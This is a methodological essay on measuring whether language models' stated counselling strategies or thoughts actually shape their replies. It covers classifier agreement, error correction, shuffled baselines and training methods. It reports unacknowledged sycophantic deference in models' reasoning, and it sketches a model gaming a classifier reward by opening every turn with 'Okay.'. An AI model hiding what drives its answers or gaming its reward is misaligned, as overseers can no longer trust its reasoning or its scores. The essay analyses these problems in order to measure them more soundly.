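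Baldo and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Two psychologists' disagreement on a turn is the number of moves that only one of them chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one psychologist codes a turn as inquiry and another codes it as inquiry and shared understanding, their disagreement is 1/2, or 0.5. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of codings of the same turn. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over codings paired at random from all the turns. Alpha is 1 if the psychologists always agree and 0 if they agree no more than random pairing would.

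The average across the ten pairs of psychologists was 0.627, and individual pairs ranged from 0.593 to 0.658. In other words, they disagreed about 37% as much as random pairing would predict. The classifier's average alpha with the five psychologists was 0.644. Agreement varied widely from move to move:

| Move | What the turn does | Turns | Psychologists | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Seeks information or detail | 1,472 | 0.710 | 0.761 |
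| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or paraphrases | 1,286 | 0.652 | 0.674 |
| Interpret | Offers a new idea about meaning or cause | 176 | 0.454 | 0.539 |
| Action planning | Turns a goal into a concrete next step | 142 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill | 79 | 0.592 | 0.670 |
| Challenge | Examines an assumption or discrepancy | 66 | 0.335 | 0.467 |
| Goal setting | Chooses what to work towards | 60 | 0.578 | 0.647 |
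| Support change | Strengthens hope or readiness to change | 47 | 0.185 | 0.326 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains a mechanism or the reason for a technique | 34 | 0.584 | 0.540 |
| Process alignment | Adjusts the pace or repairs the collaboration | 9 | 0.329 | 0.306 |

These per-move results seem to include 36 synthetic sessions that the psychologists also coded, because there are more inquiry turns than total turns in the 19 human transcripts.

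If two psychologists each label half of all turns as inquiry, an alpha of 0.710 means they disagree on about one turn in seven. Support change is much rarer. If each psychologist applies it to 20 turns in 1,000, an alpha of 0.185 means only about four turns get the label from both. They would still agree on 968 of the 1,000 turns, because neither used the label for most of the transcript. A high percentage of raw agreement is therefore very weak evidence that coders agree on where a rare move occurs.

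### What a classifier inherits from its human coders

Baldo and colleagues conclude that their classifier identifies moves at least as reliably as humans do. That may not be reliable enough for measuring an adherence rate, because when psychologists disagree about what counts as a challenge, there is no agreed label to compare with the classifier's.

The classifier also agreed with the psychologists about challenges more than they agreed with one another (0.467 compared with 0.335). That doesn't make it a better judge, because it could score higher just by giving the most typical reading. If each psychologist independently departs from that reading on one in five yes-or-no decisions, two psychologists will agree on 68% of turns (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A classifier that always gives the typical reading will agree with each of them on 80%, even if that reading is wrong.

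Repeating the classification doesn't help much either. Baldo and colleagues ran the classifier five times on 3,573 turns, and the standard deviation of each move's share of the labels was at most 0.14 percentage points. A classifier that made the same mistakes every time would also produce shares this stable.

The classifier will probably mislabel some support change turns because its prompt conflicts with both the paper and the coding manual. The paper's example of support change is a question: "What feels most important to you about making this change now?" The coding manual also assigns this move to questions that explore a client's motivation. But an extra rule in the prompt limits support change to statements that credit progress the client has already made, "never a question alone". If a model announces support change and then asks the example question, a classifier that follows this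 rule will label the turn as inquiry, and the researcher will wrongly count it as a failure to adhere.

Agreement was also lower on turns written by a model, the kind a consistency classifier has to judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the therapist, the psychologists' alpha was 0.599 in sessions where it picked its moves through tool calls and 0.522 in sessions where it did not. The classifier's alpha with the psychologists was 0.667 and 0.567, respectively. Turns may be easier to code when the model has picked a move first, but the mix of moves also differed between the two sets of sessions, and alpha depends on that mix.

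### When classifiers disagree

Different classifiers can give very different rates for the same text. The clearest demonstration is Young's (2026) study of question answering, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option, and Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the hint made a model switch to that option. Three classifiers then decided whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One type of hint, which Young calls sycophancy, appealed to someone else's opinion, such as a professor's.

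| Classifier | How it decides | Acknowledged, all hints | Acknowledged, sycophancy hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search plus panel | Sends cases without a match to three language models, which vote | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

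The two classifiers disagreed systematically. On sycophancy hints, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the panel method rejected. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.06 for sycophancy hints and at most 0.42 for any type of hint. The choice of classifier also changed how the twelve models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B was first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

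Young attributes the gap to two standards, which he calls mention and dependence. A model may note that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry and report that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer. The result also depends on which text is searched. Keyword searches in Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers.

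Classifiers can also judge adherence to a counselling strategy by different standards. If a model states "reflection", writes one reflective clause and follows it with a paragraph of advice, one classifier may accept the turn because it contains a reflection, while another may reject it because it is mostly advice. A researcher who publishes a single adherence rate has chosen one of these standards, perhaps without realising it. Running both classifiers on the same turns would at least show how much the rate depends on the standard.

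Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate, and such labels might not have settled the question. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 pieces of written reasoning, again from question answering, as faithful or unfaithful. The experts couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. Their kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Baldo and colleagues' 0.627 comes from independent coding of every turn, so the two results are not comparable.

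### Correcting for known errors

If people have labelled some of the utterances, a researcher can estimate how often the classifier errs and adjust the adherence rate. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of utterances that really carry out the strategy and that the classifier accepts. Specificity is the share of utterances that don't carry it out and that the classifier rejects. Let θ be the true adherence rate and p the rate that the classifier reports:

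p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The last term covers the utterances that the classifier accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, the first equation becomes p = 0.2 + 0.6θ. An observed rate of 0.62 therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0.70.

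The classifier's errors also shrink the measured differences between labels. Suppose a model asks a question 70% of the time under the label "question" and 30% of the time under "reflection". The measured rates will be 62% and 38%, so a true difference of 0.40 appears as 0.24. A researcher who doesn't correct for this will underestimate how much the label changes the utterance.

A classifier's errors can push its reported rate above or below the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If θ is the true proportion of good responses, the judge reports a rate of 0.3 + 0.6θ. A true rate of 0.20 is reported as 0.42, and a true rate of 0.90 as 0.84. The reported and true rates are equal only at 0.75.

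The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one. Suppose a classifier accepts 62% of 400 utterances, and the researcher has estimated its sensitivity and specificity (both 0.8) from 100 human-labelled utterances of each kind. The usual 95% interval for the raw rate runs from about 0.57 to 0.67. The interval for the corrected rate, including uncertainty in the error rates, runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. If both were 0.6, the correction would involve dividing by 0.2, so an error of one point in the raw rate would become an error of five points in the corrected rate.

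A classifier's sensitivity is harder to estimate for rare strategies. Baldo and colleagues' coded turns include only nine cases of process alignment. If a classifier recognised seven of them, its sensitivity for that move could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. Psychologists also often disagree about how to label a move, so the reference labels used for calibration are something like a majority vote.

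### Errors that depend on the stated label

A researcher who applies one correction to several sets of utterances assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on all of them. When the sets come from different dialogue models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this the judge-invariance assumption. Baldo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because their classifier's agreement with the psychologists ranged from 0.567 to 0.667 across three kinds of transcript.

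To measure the effect of a stated strategy, a researcher must also assume that the classifier's error rate doesn't depend on which label the model stated, both among utterances that carry out a given strategy and among those that don't. This assumption can easily fail when an utterance copies words from its label. Suppose a model states "reflection" and then writes, "I'd like to reflect on that with you. Have you tried talking to her?" The utterance asks a question and doesn't reflect back anything the other person said, but the classifier may label it a reflection because it contains the word "reflect".

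Suppose that 30% of a model's turns are real reflections whichever label it states, so the label has no effect on how often it reflects. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.8 under both labels. Its specificity is 0.8 under the label "question" but only 0.5 under "reflection", because of the copied words. The classifier reports reflections in 38% of turns under "question" and 59% under "reflection". This 21-point difference comes entirely from classifier errors. A correction that assumes a specificity of 0.8 under both labels would enlarge it to 35 points.

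The label changed the wording in this example, but a counsellor who relies on the label wants to know whether the model reflects, not whether it uses the word. Researchers can estimate the classifier's error rates separately for each stated label, which requires human-labelled utterances under every label. They can also delete words that come from the label or its definition and check whether the classifier's output changes.

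In an open check, the classifier takes the strategy label as input, so its errors are especially likely to depend on the label. A classifier that accepts "support" more readily than "challenge" will produce different adherence rates for the two strategies even if the model carries them out equally well.

### Models with favourite strategies

Agreement also depends on how varied a model's strategies are. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models as emotional supporters, found that models concentrate on fewer strategies than people do. A language model labelled the replies with fifteen strategies, and its labels matched human consensus fairly well on a sample of 300 (a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The gap between the most and least common strategy was 60.30 percentage points for human supporters and ranged from 70.71 to 80.25 points across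 the four model families, with Claude's the largest.

A gap of 80.25 points means that Claude's most common strategy appeared in at least 80.25% of its replies. If someone attached that strategy's label to Claude's replies at random, a perfect classifier that checked only whether the strategy was present would still report at least 80% adherence. *HEART* doesn't calculate this chance agreement, but it follows from the reported range.

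Baldo and colleagues' data have the same problem. When three models continued human transcripts without tools, 64.4% of their turns contained an inquiry. If a model also stated "inquiry" before 64.4% of its turns, with no relation between the label and the turn, the two would coincide in 0.644 × 0.644, or 41%, of turns. The problem isn't limited to models, since 56.6% of the human clinicians' turns expressed shared understanding.

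Cohen's kappa corrects for the overall frequency of each strategy, but not for agreement that comes from the context, as the earlier example showed. Adherence rates for each label are often more informative, because a model may follow "inquiry" well and "challenge" not at all, which a single average would hide.

### Turns with several strategies

Classifiers that choose a single label also cannot fully label a turn in which the speaker uses more than one strategy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) reports that supporters used at least two strategies in 17.7% of their 15,325 turns in the conversations that Liu and colleagues had collected.

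Zhu and colleagues scored predicted strategies in two ways. An exact match requires the same strategies in the same order. A partial-credit score divides the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracts the result from 1. If the model predicts "question" and the supporter used "question" and then "affirmation", the exact-match score is 0 and the partial-credit score is 0.5. If the model predicts both strategies in the wrong order, both scores are 0, even though the sets are identical. The same pair would agree perfectly under the measure that Baldo and colleagues used inside alpha.

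The choice of score can change which model scores higher. Zhu and colleagues' model that always predicts one strategy had more exact matches than a model that could predict several at once (25.21% versus 23.61%), but it scored slightly lower on partial credit (28.28 versus 28.63).

Baldo and colleagues faced a related choice when they compared models' moves with those in the clinician's actual turn. At least one of four sampled replies matched the clinician 55% of the time when a move counted only if at least three of the five psychologists had chosen it. For the same replies, the figure was 66% when one psychologist's choice was enough.

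The most lenient adherence rule accepts an utterance if it contains the stated strategy anywhere. A model can do well under that rule by writing long replies that reflect, ask, reassure and advise every time. A stricter score penalizes strategies that the model used but did not state. If the model states "reflection" and then reflects, asks and advises, the overlap is one strategy out of three.

Zhu and colleagues' output format would allow a more precise check. Their models write each strategy immediately before the part of the reply that belongs to it, so a classifier could label each part separately and compare that label with the stated strategy. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a check, and their reinforcement learning rewards the predicted strategy labels, not the text. For the model that writes one strategy and its text at a time, that training raised exact matches with the human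 supporters' strategies from 29.55% to 33.53%, but this gain doesn't show whether the model's text carries out the strategies it predicts.

### Training against a classifier

One way to improve adherence is to reward a model when a consistency classifier accepts its utterance. Lotfi and colleagues describe earlier dialogue research that used entailment classifiers in this way to make chatbots contradict their personas less often. However, the model may learn whatever cues the classifier responds to, and these might be only loosely related to the strategy.

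One rule in Baldo and colleagues' classifier prompt counts a lone "okay" or a one-word opening sentence as shared understanding. The rule is sensible for transcripts of spoken therapy, where a clinician's "okay" may well acknowledge what the client said. But a model trained against this classifier could earn the reward by starting every turn with "Okay.", without showing any understanding of the client.

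The error correction fails after such training because the old error rates no longer apply. Suppose half of a model's turns show shared understanding, both before and after training. The classifier starts with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, so it reports 50%. The model then learns to open with "Okay.", and specificity drops to 0.3. The reported rate rises to 75%. A researcher who still uses the old error rates will get a corrected rate of 92%, although the true rate is still 50%.

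A researcher should therefore evaluate a trained model with a classifier that was not used in its training, and estimate that classifier's error rates from the trained model's utterances. This helps only partly, since two classifiers may respond to the same cues. For example, Young's keyword search and language-model panel gave almost identical results on sycophancy hints because the panel classified only the cases that the search had missed.

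### Shuffling labels within similar contexts

A shuffled baseline helps show how much of an adherence rate reflects a link between individual labels and utterances. The researcher groups turns with similar contexts, shuffles the stated labels among the utterances within each group, and runs the classifier on the shuffled pairs. After repeating this many times, the researcher subtracts the average shuffled rate from the real one.

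Shuffling within groups removes much of the agreement that comes from the strategies a model uses most often and from the stage of the conversation. In an open check, it also reveals whether a classifier accepts nearly any label. If 85% of real pairs pass but 80% of shuffled pairs pass too, the 85% is very little evidence that the utterances match their stated strategies.

The researcher should group turns by whatever influences both the label and the utterance. Baldo and colleagues found that action planning becomes more common as a session goes on, and that both clinicians and models tend to repeat the previous turn's move. So turns in the same group should match at least on the stage of the session and the previous move, and probably also on what the client has just said.

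In the earlier example with contexts A and B, shuffling within each context would give a baseline equal to the real rate of 82%, so the test would correctly find no effect of the label. But real groups always mix contexts to some degree. Suppose one group contains 80% of turns from context A and 20% from context B, and another group has the reverse. The baseline would then be about 62%. The remaining 20 points would look like an effect of the label, even though they come entirely from differences in context that the grouping missed.

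Repeated samples from exactly the same context solve that problem, under the conditions set out earlier. If shuffling the labels among those samples reduces agreement by more than chance would, the label affects either the utterance or the words that sway the classifier. The shuffled baseline can't separate these two effects, because a word copied from the label stays in its utterance when the label is moved to another.

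Shuffling can also miss a real effect. If a model always states "reflection" in a given context, every shuffle reproduces the original pairs, so the difference is zero even if the label strongly controls the utterance.

Free-text thoughts need a different procedure because shuffling them between conversations also changes the topic. A thought from another conversation may mention a divorce when the present client is worried about an exam, and the classifier will reject the pair for that reason alone. The shuffled rate will then be too low, which makes the real thoughts look more influential than they are. A researcher can avoid this by extracting the strategy that each thought names and shuffling only those names, but the check then doesn't cover the rest of the thought.

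## Comparing models with and without a stated strategy

Researchers run a model on the same conversations with and without a strategy step and compare the results. This shows what the model would have said if it had stated no strategy, which shuffling labels can't show. Developers often make this comparison to learn whether the step makes the model a better counsellor.

Let c₀ be the plain context and c₁ the same context with instructions to state a strategy first. The two arms of the experiment produce utterances from these distributions:

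without the step: p(u | c₀)

with the step: p(u | c₁) = Σ p(s | c₁) × p(u | c₁, s), summed over all strategies s

The model that states a strategy gets different instructions from the model that doesn't. It also writes extra tokens before it replies, and so does extra computation, and it has often had extra training. A difference in their utterances could come from any of these or from the content of the strategy.

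Suppose the instructions include a definition of a good reflection that raises the share of reflections from 30% to 60%, whichever label the model writes. The comparison will show a 30-point increase that the label did not cause.

The comparison can also miss a real effect, because the second distribution averages over strategies. Suppose a model without the strategy step reflects half the time and asks a question half the time. With the step, it writes "reflection" or "question" equally often and always follows that label. Both arms then contain the same mix of utterances, so the comparison shows no difference even though the label determines whether the model reflects or asks a question on every turn.

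### Thoughts reconstructed from replies

MIThinker, which Yang and colleagues trained to write counsellors' thoughts, is a useful case because a separate model writes the reply. Its training data consist of 31,444 thoughts that a language model reconstructed from 2,322 real counsellor replies and their strategy labels.

Yang and colleagues kept a thought only if GPT-4o's reply with it was closer in meaning to the counsellor's than a reply without it. Otherwise, they had a language model revise the thought up to five times. This filter tests whether a thought helps GPT-4o predict what the counsellor said. It can't show that the counsellor had the thought, because a note written afterwards by someone who had read the reply would pass just as easily. A "thought" that simply repeated the reply would do best. A thought that carries no information can also pass by chance. If the two replies differ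 only through random sampling, it has an even chance of passing at the first attempt and another with each revision.

The prompt told the model not to preview the reply, but some of the reply's content probably leaked into the thoughts anyway. In one example, a client who has never tried to quit smoking claims that he could. The reconstructed thought suggests a closed question, such as asking him to rate how ready he is to quit, which is nearly a draft of the next turn. For the same conversation, MIThinker, which hadn't seen the reply, also suggested a closed question but didn't specify what to ask.

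Results on held-out conversations suggest that such leakage was common. GPT-4o wrote replies with no thought, with MIThinker's thoughts and with the reconstructed thoughts:

| Thought given to GPT-4o | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Same strategy as the counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 14.33 | 25.32% |
| Written by MIThinker | 3.85 | 19.04 | 44.04% |
| Reconstructed from the real reply | 24.23 | 42.24 | 91.28% |

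BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, so a jump from 1.48 to 24.23 means that the replies often repeated the counsellor's phrasing. Knowing the right strategy label could hardly have caused this, since GPT-4's single-word BLEU score rose by less than a point when Sun and colleagues gave it the label of the counsellor's real turn. The reconstructed thoughts must have contained much more specific information about the reply.

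These results are also the study's best evidence that a written thought can change a reply, although Yang and colleagues present them as an upper bound on their system's performance. Each row used the same conversations, and different thoughts led to very different replies. The filter also used GPT-4o, so the reconstructed thoughts had already worked on that model. But Llama-3 70B, which the filter did not use, improved nearly as much, from 1.27 to 19.52 on BLEU-4.

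It is less clear how much of this effect came from the strategy. If a thought contains a draft of the reply, it can influence the reply because the model copies the draft. MIThinker is not given the real reply when it is in use, but it seems to have learned to draft one. In a conversation about drug use, its thought proposes a simple reflection and includes the wording "You realize it's something you shouldn't have done". If the replying model copies that sentence, the thought has caused the utterance, but changing "simple reflection" to "open question" elsewhere in the thought might not change the reply.

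MIThinker's training did nothing to discourage this. Yang and colleagues first trained it on the reconstructed thoughts with supervised learning, then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. These were for covering all the required parts, matching the reconstructed thought's strategy and assessment of the client, and reasoning that a separate reward model rated as sound. All three depend only on the thought, so MIThinker's reward was the same whether or not the other model followed it.

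### What the thoughts changed in simulated sessions

Yang and colleagues then tested whole counselling sessions with 190 simulated clients, played by GPT-4o. They counted a session as a success if the counsellor drew out the client's motivation to change. MindfulMI is their name for a counsellor that combines MIThinker's thoughts with a general-purpose model. CAMI is an earlier counsellor with separate modules for the client's state, the topic, the strategy and the reply. These are the results with GPT-4o as the model that writes the replies:

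| Counsellor | What it adds before the reply | Successful sessions | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 31.5% | 0.28 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4o's own thought | 33.2% | 0.30 |
| Chain of strategy | One or two strategies chosen by GPT-4o, with guidance | 37.9% | 0.32 |
| MindfulMI | A thought from MIThinker | 46.8% | 1.17 |
| CAMI | Output from several modules | 53.1% | 0.76 |

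The base model and chain of thought differ by about three clients. MindfulMI's lead over the base model is much larger, at 15.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 25 points if the sessions are treated as independent. On the same assumption, its 8.9-point lead over chain of strategy and its 6.3-point deficit against CAMI could both be due to chance.

MindfulMI's thoughts therefore probably helped, but the arms differ in more than the content of the thoughts. MindfulMI's prompt is the base prompt plus a paragraph telling GPT-4o to follow a thought process from an "MI expert". The chain-of-thought prompt doesn't present GPT-4o's own thought as an expert's, and it adds definitions of eight counselling techniques. The prompt used to generate the chain-of-strategy replies leaves out the base prompt's explanation of motivational interviewing. MindfulMI's advantage could come from the thoughts'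 content, their supposed expert origin, or their length. MIThinker trained on thoughts of about 300 tokens, while GPT-4o's own thought in the smoking example is two sentences long.

The length of MIThinker's thoughts alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a longer thought than MIThinker in the smoking example. It succeeded in 33.2% of sessions, compared with 30.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 49.5% for the ordinary model with MIThinker's thoughts. However, the extra training also changed the model that wrote the replies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

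The base model offered about one reflection for every four questions, while MindfulMI offered slightly more reflections than questions (last column of the table). The classifier used for these counts had a test accuracy of just over 70%. MIThinker's thoughts clearly affected the overall mix of utterances, but a single fixed instruction to offer about as many reflections as questions might have done the same, without any thought about the particular turn. Adding an arm with that instruction would have helped separate a general change of style from turn-by-turn guidance.

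The expert ratings don't fill this gap, because nobody asked the experts whether the reply followed the thought. Experts judged thoughts in 60 contexts, compared pairs of thoughts in another 40, and rated whole sessions. The closest question was whether the reasoning behind the chosen strategy was correct. MIThinker averaged 0.65 on that question, where 1 means correct, 0 neutral and −1 incorrect.

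### Therapeutic moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues tested three models in three arms. In the first, the models had ten therapeutic moves available as tools, plus an eleventh for turns with no defined move, and had to call at least one tool before every reply. In the second, the system prompt contained the same descriptions of the moves, but the models had no tools. In the third, they had neither. The second arm rules out the explanation that the descriptions alone account for any difference between the first and third.

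They compared how often each model made each move with how often human clinicians did. The average difference, in percentage points, was:

| Arm | Average of the three models | GPT 5.6 Terra | GLM 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.83 | 9.26 | 4.75 | 9.49 |
| List in the prompt | 7.28 | 8.07 | 4.59 | 9.17 |
| Tools | 4.18 | 2.18 | 2.84 | 7.53 |

The descriptions alone had little effect, so the improvement with tools must come mainly from something else. One possibility is that the models had to commit to a move before replying. But a tool call also required the model to fill in a field, such as a short summary of what the client had expressed, which is a small stated thought. The tool then returned advice on how to write the turn, just before the model replied. After a call to "inquiry", for instance, the advice was to ask one question at a time and anchor it to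 a specific moment. The prompt arm had no equivalent of this advice.

The tools also raised the chance that at least one of four sampled replies matched the clinician's move at a given turn, from 55% to 63% under the majority standard and from 66% to 73% when one psychologist's choice was enough to count as a match.

These gains could come from a change in how often the models use each move overall. When the models continued human transcripts, tools cut the share of turns with an inquiry from 64.4% to 44.1% and doubled the share that expressed shared understanding, from 18.2% to 36.4%. Clinicians expressed shared understanding in 56.6% of their turns and inquired in 27.4%. A model that uses the clinicians' most common move more often will match them more often, even if it chooses when to use that move at random.

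A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Consider only these two moves, and suppose that each of the four samples contains them at the model's overall rate, whatever the client has just said. Without tools, the chance that at least one sample matches is

0.274 × (1 − 0.356⁴) + 0.566 × (1 − 0.818⁴) ≈ 0.58

With tools, the same calculation gives about 0.72, a rise of 14 points. Baldo and colleagues observed a rise of only 8 points, so their result is not evidence that the tools helped the models choose the right moment for a move.

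The effect was also much smaller when the models led whole sessions with simulated clients. In those sessions, tools reduced inquiry from 46.0% to 43.2% of turns and raised shared understanding from 44.8% to 49.4%. The effect of a strategy step in one kind of conversation may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another.

Baldo and colleagues don't report how often a model's reply made the move it had called. This should be easy to work out from the transcripts, since each turn has both a tool call and a label from their move classifier. A low rate would suggest that the tools worked through the extra advice or the extra step rather than the chosen move. As explained earlier, a high rate would show only that the call and the reply agree, though the chosen move could still have guided the reply.

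### Training a reply to depend on the strategy

Because an ordinary model may ignore its stated strategy, some researchers have tried training models to follow theirs. In an early attempt from question answering, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, used a language model with 20 billion parameters to write a short rationale for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. A much smaller model then read the question and the rationales and picked an answer. The researchers worried that the smaller model would learn to answer from the question alone.

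So they also trained it on damaged rationales. Sometimes they hid the whole rationale, and sometimes they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones. With an intact rationale, the model learned to put all its probability on the correct answer. With a damaged one, its target was softer:

target = (1 − ε) × correct answer + ε × equal probability for every answer

With four possible answers and ε = 0.2, for example, the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. This target therefore penalizes the model for staying fully confident without a usable rationale, but not for keeping the same answer.

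This training raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 59.48% to 61.67%. As a stress test, Wang and colleagues generated rationales from a randomly chosen question while keeping the original answer options. Accuracy fell by 2.62 points with these mismatched rationales, compared with 0.88 for a model with standard training. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the drops were 1.55 and 0.35 points, respectively.

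The training made the answers depend only slightly more on the rationales. Even with rationales for the wrong question, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was about 59.05%, compared with 58.68% for a model that had never used rationales. The answering model could still get most of its answers from the question and the options.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tackled the problem from the other side. They trained a model's written reasoning to reveal what its answers depend on. In their main experiments, they added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and the answer and predicted what the first model would say without the cue. In their notation, reasoning r counts as faithful if

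g(x, r, y, x′) = y′

where g is the simulator, x and y are the original question and answer, and x′ and y′ are the changed question and the model's answer to it. Training makes reasoning that passes this test more likely and reasoning that fails it less likely. When the model's reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to state openly whether the cue had influenced the answer, and successful rewrites became new training examples.

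Hase and Potts summarise the gains as 35 points on questions with cues and 2 points on more general variations of a question. The scores for cues are the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a model can't score well by attributing every answer to a cue. Before training, the simulator identified only 12% of the answers that a cue had changed on one dataset. After training, it identified 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

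The answers changed little. One model kept agreeing with a user who thought that eating her husband's last donut was acceptable, but its reasoning now included an admission that it was adjusting its answer to suit her. The admission makes the reasoning a better report of what influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning has more influence on the answer, since the model might defer to the user just as often if someone deleted the admission.

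Both methods would need changes before they could work in dialogue. A softer target makes sense when there are four possible answers, but a model that is less confident about every word of a reply will just write worse sentences. A dialogue version of Wang and colleagues' method could instead compare the probability of a reply u after its own strategy s with the probability of the same reply after a different strategy s′, and train the model to increase

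log p(u | c, s) − log p(u | c, s′)

A model could satisfy this objective by writing nonsense whenever the strategy looks unusual, because that would also make u unlikely after s′. To prevent this, the training data should include a good reply for each strategy. Transcripts contain only one reply per context, so counsellors would have to write others, for example a reflection and an open question for the same context. Experts could reject strategies that would be harmful in that context, because a model trained to follow its stated strategy will also follow a bad one, such as giving advice to a client who isn't ready for it.

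A dialogue version of Hase and Potts' method would need pairs of conversations that differ in one respect. Suppose a client mentions a death, and the model writes in its thought that it will reflect because the client is grieving. In the second conversation, the client mentions the same death but seems at peace with it. The simulator would read the thought from the first conversation and predict whether the model still reflects in the second. The answers in the original study were single letters or words, but a classifier would have to label dialogue replies. The model would also have to reply to each conversation several times, because one sample isn't enough to tell whether a reflection has become less likely.

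### Testing with kinds of edit the model hasn't trained on

A researcher who has trained a model to react to altered strategies can't use the same alterations to show that the training worked, because the model may have learned only to recognise them. For example, if the training scatters random words through 30% of a rationale, the model could learn to lower its confidence whenever the text looks garbled, without using the meaning of normal text any more than before. It would then pass every test that uses garbled text.

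The stress test in *PINTO* avoids this problem because its mismatched rationales are fluent, unlike the damaged ones in training. That makes the extra drop in accuracy more convincing, even though it is small. The type of damage used in training also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues trained only with hidden rationales, accuracy on CommonsenseQA still rose slightly, to 60.46%. But their measure of how much a rationale helps predict the model's answer fell from 18.75 under standard training to 17.44. Training with random tokens alone raised it to 22.54.

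Hase and Potts show that the effects of such training can be narrow. Their models were trained on cues in favour of an answer and did well on new cues of that kind. In one model, the score for these cues rose from 34% to 72%, while the score for cues against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on more general changes to a question.

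A researcher should therefore hold out whole kinds of edit, not just new examples of the same kind. If a dialogue model was trained on swapped labels, the test could use thoughts that keep the label but give a different plan, or new strategies given to the model only as a definition. A model that has learned to use its stated strategy should respond to these edits too.

### A control with a strategy from another dialogue

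None of these dialogue experiments includes an arm with a strategy step of the same length that contains the wrong strategy. A researcher could fill the step with a strategy that the same system wrote in another dialogue. The instructions, the format and the amount of text would stay the same, and only the content would differ. The total effect of the step then splits into two parts:

own strategy − no strategy = (own strategy − borrowed strategy) + (borrowed strategy − no strategy)

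The second-to-last term measures how much the right content matters. The last term measures the effect of having a step whose content wasn't meant for this conversation.

Suppose that a model's own strategy in a set of contexts is "reflection" and the borrowed one is "question". The share of replies that ask a question could follow several patterns:

| No strategy | Own strategy ("reflection") | Borrowed strategy ("question") | Likely explanation |
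|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | The step makes the model ask less, whatever it contains |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | The strategy controls the reply, but a comparison with and without it finds nothing |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | The strategy controls the reply, and the usual comparison reveals part of the effect |

The comparison has to measure what the reply does as well as how good it is. If a borrowed strategy lowers success rates, the model may have followed an unsuitable strategy, or the irrelevant text may have disrupted its reply. If success rates stay the same, the strategy may have had no effect on the reply, or it may have suited the client equally well. Checking whether the replies carry out the borrowed strategy distinguishes these cases.

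Borrowed strategies should also come from the same stage of a session, since a plan for saying goodbye would not make sense in the first minute. Some will match the model's own strategy by chance, especially if the model uses one strategy much more often than others. The researcher should analyse those cases separately because they show what happens when only the source of the strategy changes.

Borrowed free-text thoughts raise the same difficulty as shuffled ones, because a thought about another client's divorce may stand out so much that the model ignores it. MIThinker's thoughts begin with an assessment of the client and end with a choice of strategy, so a researcher could keep the assessment and borrow only the strategy, without any details about the other client. The researcher should also remove any draft of the reply from both the original and the borrowed thoughts, or the test will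 mostly measure whether the model copies the draft.

A researcher could run this control on both dialogue systems described here without new training. MindfulMI passes a written thought from one model to another, so the researcher only has to substitute a different thought and keep the heading that presents it as an expert's thought process. With Baldo and colleagues' tools, the researcher could replace both the call and the returned advice with those for another move. Replacing only the advice would show how much of the tools' effect comes from the advice alone.

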